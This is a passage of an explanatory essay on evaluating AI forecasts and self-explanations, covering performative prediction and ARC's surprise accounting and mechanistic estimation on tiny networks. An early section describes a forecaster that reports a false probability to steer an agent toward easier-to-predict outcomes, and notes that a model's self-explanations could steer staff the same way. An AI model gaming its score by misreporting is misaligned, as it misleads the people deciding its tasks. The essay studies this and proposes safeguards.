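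Even honest reports can be a problem when more than one is possible. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each match the probability that results from publishing them. The expected squared error is 0.24 for 0.6 and 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer 0.1, which probably saves the bank, to 0.9, which probably ruins it.

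A forecaster can also steer decisions towards cases that are easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues describe an agent who takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 0.5 and 0.25. An honest forecaster sends the agent to the better action and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who claims that the better action has only a 0.2 chance sends the agent to the worse one, and has an expected error of 0.19 because that outcome is easier to forecast. Nobody finds out that the 0.2 was false, because the agent never takes the better action. Something similar could happen if staff used a model's explanations of itself to decide which tasks to give it.

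Boeken and colleagues propose scoring the forecast by an estimate of the divergence alone, which removes the reward for making outcomes predictable. Subtracting the entropy changes the best report here because the forecast influences the outcome. In the example with a probability of 0.49 + 0.3r, the divergence is zero at 0.7 and 0.011 at 0.85, so the honest report of 0.7 scores better. This method is hard to apply in most fields because each outcome happens once, but an evaluator of AI models can run the model many times after the same forecast, or read its probabilities. A model with complete control over its behaviour could still get a perfect score whatever it reported, by matching its behaviour to the forecast.

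The simplest protection is to record the model's outputs before asking it for an explanation. For training, Oesterheld and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the outcome probabilities fixed while the forecast improves. This precaution matters because Mayne and colleagues suggest NSG as a training target for explanations. If training also changed the model's answers, a developer could get a high NSG because the model had become easier to predict. Some users might welcome a more predictable model, but the high score would not be evidence that its explanations had become more revealing.

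### Charging for the explanation

A reader with a computer and a copy of a model's weights can predict every output as well as anyone could, even though the weights explain nothing. Forbidding the reader to run the model rules out this extreme case, but it doesn't help an evaluator choose between a one-line rule and a hundred-page description that predicts slightly better.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, has two ways of counting the explanation itself against the score. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny neural networks, illustrates both. The target is a single number, such as a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. The reader is an algorithm that estimates this number from the network's structure, and ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Averaging the network's results on a sample of inputs doesn't count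 as one, because that shows how often the network is right without explaining why.

One of the two methods is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sets out as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both parts are in bits. The surprise of the explanation counts how many things it had to specify, or how many checks had to pass. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the network's behaviour still looks to someone who has read the explanation.

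ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true/false inputs. Someone with no explanation would give TRUE a probability of one half each time, so the surprise is 256 bits. If they learn that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, the surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits. Learning this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND, so the total is 107.25 bits. The full explanation is that the lower half of the circuit is the exact negation of the upper half, so one of them must be TRUE on every input. Checking this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

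The surprise given the explanation is the total log loss, in bits, of a reader who forecasts TRUE with the stated probability for every input. Surprise accounting adds the number of bits needed to specify the explanation. A copy of the weights would bring the log loss to zero but would add every bit needed to write the weights down. The number of bits assigned to an explanation depends on judgement, because counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that AND and OR were equally likely beforehand, and a different assumption would give a different total.

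### A network with ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC analyses in AlgZoo has ten parameters. It belongs to a family of networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. This one takes a list of two numbers, so it has to find the position of the smaller one. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 random inputs.

The network chooses between the positions of the two numbers, x₀ and x₁, according to the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive. The coefficients depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, the network is always right if a particular one of the coefficients is larger. In the other two, it is almost always right if the coefficients are nearly equal. The explanation consists of checking these claims.

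| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of four is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of two regions | 22 |
| Surprise left afterwards | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. Writing out ten parameters at 32 bits each would take 320 bits, so the explanation also needs far fewer bits than a copy.

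The same analysis predicts the error rate. Near-equality to 1 part in 2¹¹ implies one mistake in about 2π × 2¹¹, or roughly 13,000, and the measured rate is very close to this. Estimating the accuracy this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs, whereas the explanation needed a handful of calculations.

### Competing with random sampling

That comparison is ARC's other way of penalising an explanation for the resources it uses. It measures the squared error of an estimate for a given amount of computation, and the baseline is random sampling, which uses no explanation. If the evaluator averages N random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least this well, and calls this the "matching sampling principle". Under the conjecture, every network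 has an explanation, no longer than some fixed multiple of the network's size, from which an algorithm can produce the estimate in about the time that N runs would take.

A copy of the weights satisfies the limit on length, but the algorithm already has the weights. Its running time is limited, so an explanation is valuable only if it saves computation. Suppose a network signals a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs.

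The principle as first stated let the explanation contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by giving the network an extra input, the context. The algorithm must estimate the average output for a randomly drawn context, and its error is averaged over contexts. The explanation is too short to list an answer for every context, just as an explanation of a spam filter can't list the filter's output on every held-out message.

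The weakness of squared error for very rare outputs also affects this comparison. If an output has probability p, estimating zero gives a squared error of p², while estimating p from N samples gives an average squared error of about p/N. Estimating zero therefore scores better than sampling when N is below 1/p. For an output with probability one in a million, its squared error is about 100 times smaller than the average from 10,000 samples.

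ARC has only a partial understanding of some very small networks. For a network with 32 parameters that handles lists of three numbers, its researchers roughly matched sampling and think they more or less have a full understanding. The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters, takes lists of ten and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Checking every region is infeasible because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 internal neurons do. One roughly tracks the largest number before the latest, or zero if all the earlier numbers were negative. They used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But they couldn't turn their understanding into an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy, so the explanation is incomplete by ARC's standard. Matching sampling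 on the trained network is still an open challenge, and ARC says it would consider a solution a major breakthrough.

There has been more progress on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) covers networks with random weights and random inputs. The method starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as means and variances, and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network. In theory, its advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also did well on rare outputs. Using the same amount of computation as N samples, it in some cases estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent.

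The method works less well on deep networks, and it is often slower than sampling when run on actual hardware because ARC hasn't tuned it for speed. It also uses no explanation, since random weights have no learned structure to describe. For trained networks, ARC expects the algorithm to need some form of advice about which statistics to track, updated at each step of training, but ARC hasn't yet found a way to produce that advice.
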